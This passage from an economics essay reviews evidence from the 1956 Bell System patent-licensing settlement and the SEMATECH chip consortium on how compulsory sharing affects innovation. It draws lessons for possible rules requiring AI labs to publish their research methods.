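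In an earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical class and number of earlier citations. They used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, so that the suit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. The two groups attracted nearly the same number of citations until 1954. Bell's patents began to attract more in 1955, after Bell had proposed compulsory licensing to settle the suit, and the difference faded around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

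The table gives the change from 1955 to 1960. The percentages compare it with the number of citations the patents would probably have received without the settlement:

| Who cited the Bell patents | Change per 100 patents a year | Change in % |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +2.0 | +17% |
| Young and small ones only | +1.4 | +32% |
| Older or larger ones only | +0.6 (not statistically significant) | +6% |
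| Bell itself | −0.6 | About −30% |
| Everyone, including Bell | +1.6 (weakly significant) | About +13% |

"Young and small" means a company or individual that had first applied for a patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. These newcomers accounted for about 70% of the increase, although they made only a third of all citations to Bell's patents. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6% of a product's price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange, but new companies had few patents to offer.

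General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, so the settlement gave them nothing new. They made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, and they did not cite them more after the settlement. This makes it less likely that other companies' citations rose simply because Bell's fields were booming.

Watzinger and colleagues also found that total patenting rose by about 25% in narrow technical fields where Bell had a newly free patent, relative to similar fields where it had none. This result is less certain because the rise began in 1953, before anyone expected free licenses. Bell may also have patented more in fields that were about to grow anyway.

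### Why telephone equipment was different

Nearly all the extra citations came from patents that had little to do with telephones. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product".

The evidence does not rule out an effect in telecommunications. The estimated increase in citations by young and small inventors there was about 0.3 per 100 Bell patents a year, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But they would have made only about 0.9 without the settlement, so a sizable percentage increase is still possible.

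The government sued Bell again in 1974 and eventually broke it up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting then rose by 19%, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. This supports the view that a lack of customers had held outsiders back. An AI lab's published methods might likewise do little for rivals that lacked chips or customers.

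### Bell's own research

Bell built on its old patents less than before, as the table shows, but it did not shrink its research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of its revenue through 1960. Bell patented only slightly less in total than Watzinger and colleagues expected from the growth of other companies in the same fields. Its research shifted toward telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

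This is poor evidence that companies keep inventing when they have to share. Bell was a monopoly whose regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its investment, so it had little reason to economize on research. The settlement also let it charge reasonable royalties on new inventions, at about the same rates as before. Investors don't seem to have minded the terms. AT&T's shares rose by about 11% relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, when the attorney general and Bell's managers were discussing how to resolve the case, presumably because a breakup was becoming less likely.

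Bell did react where it had something to gain. From the first half of 1955, its pending patent applications took unusually long to be granted, which is consistent with Bell trying to delay them past the cutoff date so that it could still earn royalties. AI labs that knew when a publication rule would start might also try to time their discoveries around the date.

### The transistor

Other companies gained access to the transistor, Bell's most important invention of the period, before the settlement. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power during the lawsuit, so they offered licenses on standard terms. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day transistor symposium that included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty companies then bought licenses, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

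From 1953, citations to patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by 52% relative to similar patents. They did not rise much further when the royalty fell from 2% to nothing in 1956. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking this estimate at face value, because few inventions are comparable to the transistor. But the timing suggests that access mattered more than price, and Bell's teaching probably helped too. An AI lab required to publish a paper, but not to teach others how to apply it, might share less than Bell did in 1952.

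### Chip makers that pooled their research

By the 1980s the American chip industry was losing ground to Japan. In 1987 Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and other leading companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve how they manufactured chips. It had 14 members and an annual budget of about $200 million, of which the Defense Department paid just under half.

Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, so its members still competed on products.

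Originally, only members could license SEMATECH's knowledge for the first two years, and equipment makers could not sell machines developed with its help to nonmembers for one year. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, but members kept first claim on new equipment, which gave them a head start of six to nine months.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined how SEMATECH membership affected research spending, using financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 companies, including six of its members. Members' average spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterward, while non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. Many of the non-members were new companies, which may have done more research than the ones they replaced, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's age, its usual spending and industry-wide changes from year to year.

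They estimated that SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending, including their dues, by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. In 1991, a drop of 1.4% of sales was about $300 million, or 9% of research spending by all companies in the sample. The estimate is relative to non-members, so if SEMATECH led non-members to spend more, the true cut was smaller.

### Less duplication or less incentive

Irwin and Klenow thought the most likely reason for the cut was less duplication. Suppose a company spends x on its own research, the members together pay dues of S, and the government doubles the dues. If a dollar of SEMATECH research is worth θ dollars of the company's own, the company has the benefit of

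$$E = x + 2\theta S.$$

A company can cut x by 2θS and keep E unchanged. With 14 equal members, each paying 1% of sales, S is 14% of one company's sales. Each company can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, and its total spending, including dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales requires a θ of only about 0.09. So even if a SEMATECH dollar were worth nine cents of in-house research to each member, less duplication could explain the whole cut.

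SEMATECH's members might have had less incentive to invent, because rivals would share the benefit of any discovery. Compulsory dues limited this effect on research inside SEMATECH, but members were free to cut their private research. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang raise the possibility that rivals could also learn more easily from that private research.

Companies would spend less under either explanation, but they would end up knowing just as much if they cut only duplicated work, and less if they cut back because they had less incentive to do research. Productivity data might have helped settle the question, but they were too noisy. Members' inflation-adjusted sales per employee grew by 13.1% a year after 1988, compared with 8.9% for non-members. After adjustment, Irwin and Klenow's estimates of SEMATECH's effect ranged from slightly negative to almost six percentage points a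 year, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Research spending may not have fallen. Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data and found serious mistakes in the published results. After correction, the estimated effect of membership was a drop in research spending of about 1.5% of sales when larger companies were given more weight, but almost no drop when all companies were weighted equally. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang extended the data to 1998 and added 46 companies, but the estimates remained very imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

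They also pointed out that sharing can make companies spend more. Suppose two companies each need the same preliminary research, which costs 12, before starting a project of their own that costs 5 and earns 14. Alone, each would lose 3 and wouldn't start. If they split the preliminary research, each pays 6 for it and 5 for its own project, and gains 3. Total research spending rises from 0 to 22. The formula above leaves this out because it treats joint research as a replacement for a company's own.

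### Whether chip technology slowed down

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether SEMATECH sped up or slowed improvements in chips. The available evidence shows no sign of a slowdown. One of SEMATECH's early goals was to shrink the lines etched onto a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, and in 1992 it planned to shorten the time between new generations of technology. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for paying about $17 million a year.

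According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. These projects led to new manufacturing equipment, more reliable machines and common standards for connecting them. Members also planned the industry's technical goals together. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that many observers credited this kind of planning for the industry's average growth of 15% a year over about a decade, though industry growth is not the same as technical progress.

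The American semiconductor industry recovered during SEMATECH's early years, but it also benefited from a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift from memory chips toward microprocessors. Members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that the research was useful.

### Does sharing reduce effort?

If Irwin and Klenow's estimate is right, sharing led members to spend 10.6% of sales on research in 1991 instead of 12%, a cut of about 12%. But they lost nothing if they cut only work that another member was also doing.

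The Bell case also covers outsiders, whom SEMATECH's accounts leave out. Outsiders' citations to Bell's patents rose by more than Bell's own citations to them fell, so total citations increased. A disclosure rule could therefore speed up the field even if it led AI labs to spend less, provided enough other people built on what the labs published.

However, the newcomers that gained most from Bell's patents could often start with little money. A start-up that learned a frontier lab's training method would still need expensive computing power. It might build cheaper models or better products, but it would have trouble challenging the leaders. Other large labs would be best able to use the method, and their closest counterparts in the Bell case, established companies, increased their citations to Bell's patents by only about 6%. The increase would probably be larger in AI, because many large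 companies could already license Bell's patents before the settlement, while a lab cannot license a method that its rival won't reveal.

SEMATECH had almost the opposite bias. Its minimum dues weighed most heavily on companies with chip sales below $100 million, and some small chip makers said they could not afford to join. Members chose to share only manufacturing research and kept their product designs to themselves. AI labs would find it harder to separate the two, because a better training method is often what makes one lab's model better than another's.

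Bell's order perhaps differs most from a publication rule for AI in its timing. It required free licensing only for inventions Bell had already made, so it could not weaken the incentive to make them. If a government ordered AI labs to publish everything they had discovered so far but let them keep later discoveries secret, outsiders would learn a great deal and the labs would still profit from the next breakthrough. Such an order would probably speed up the race, unless the labs expected a second order.
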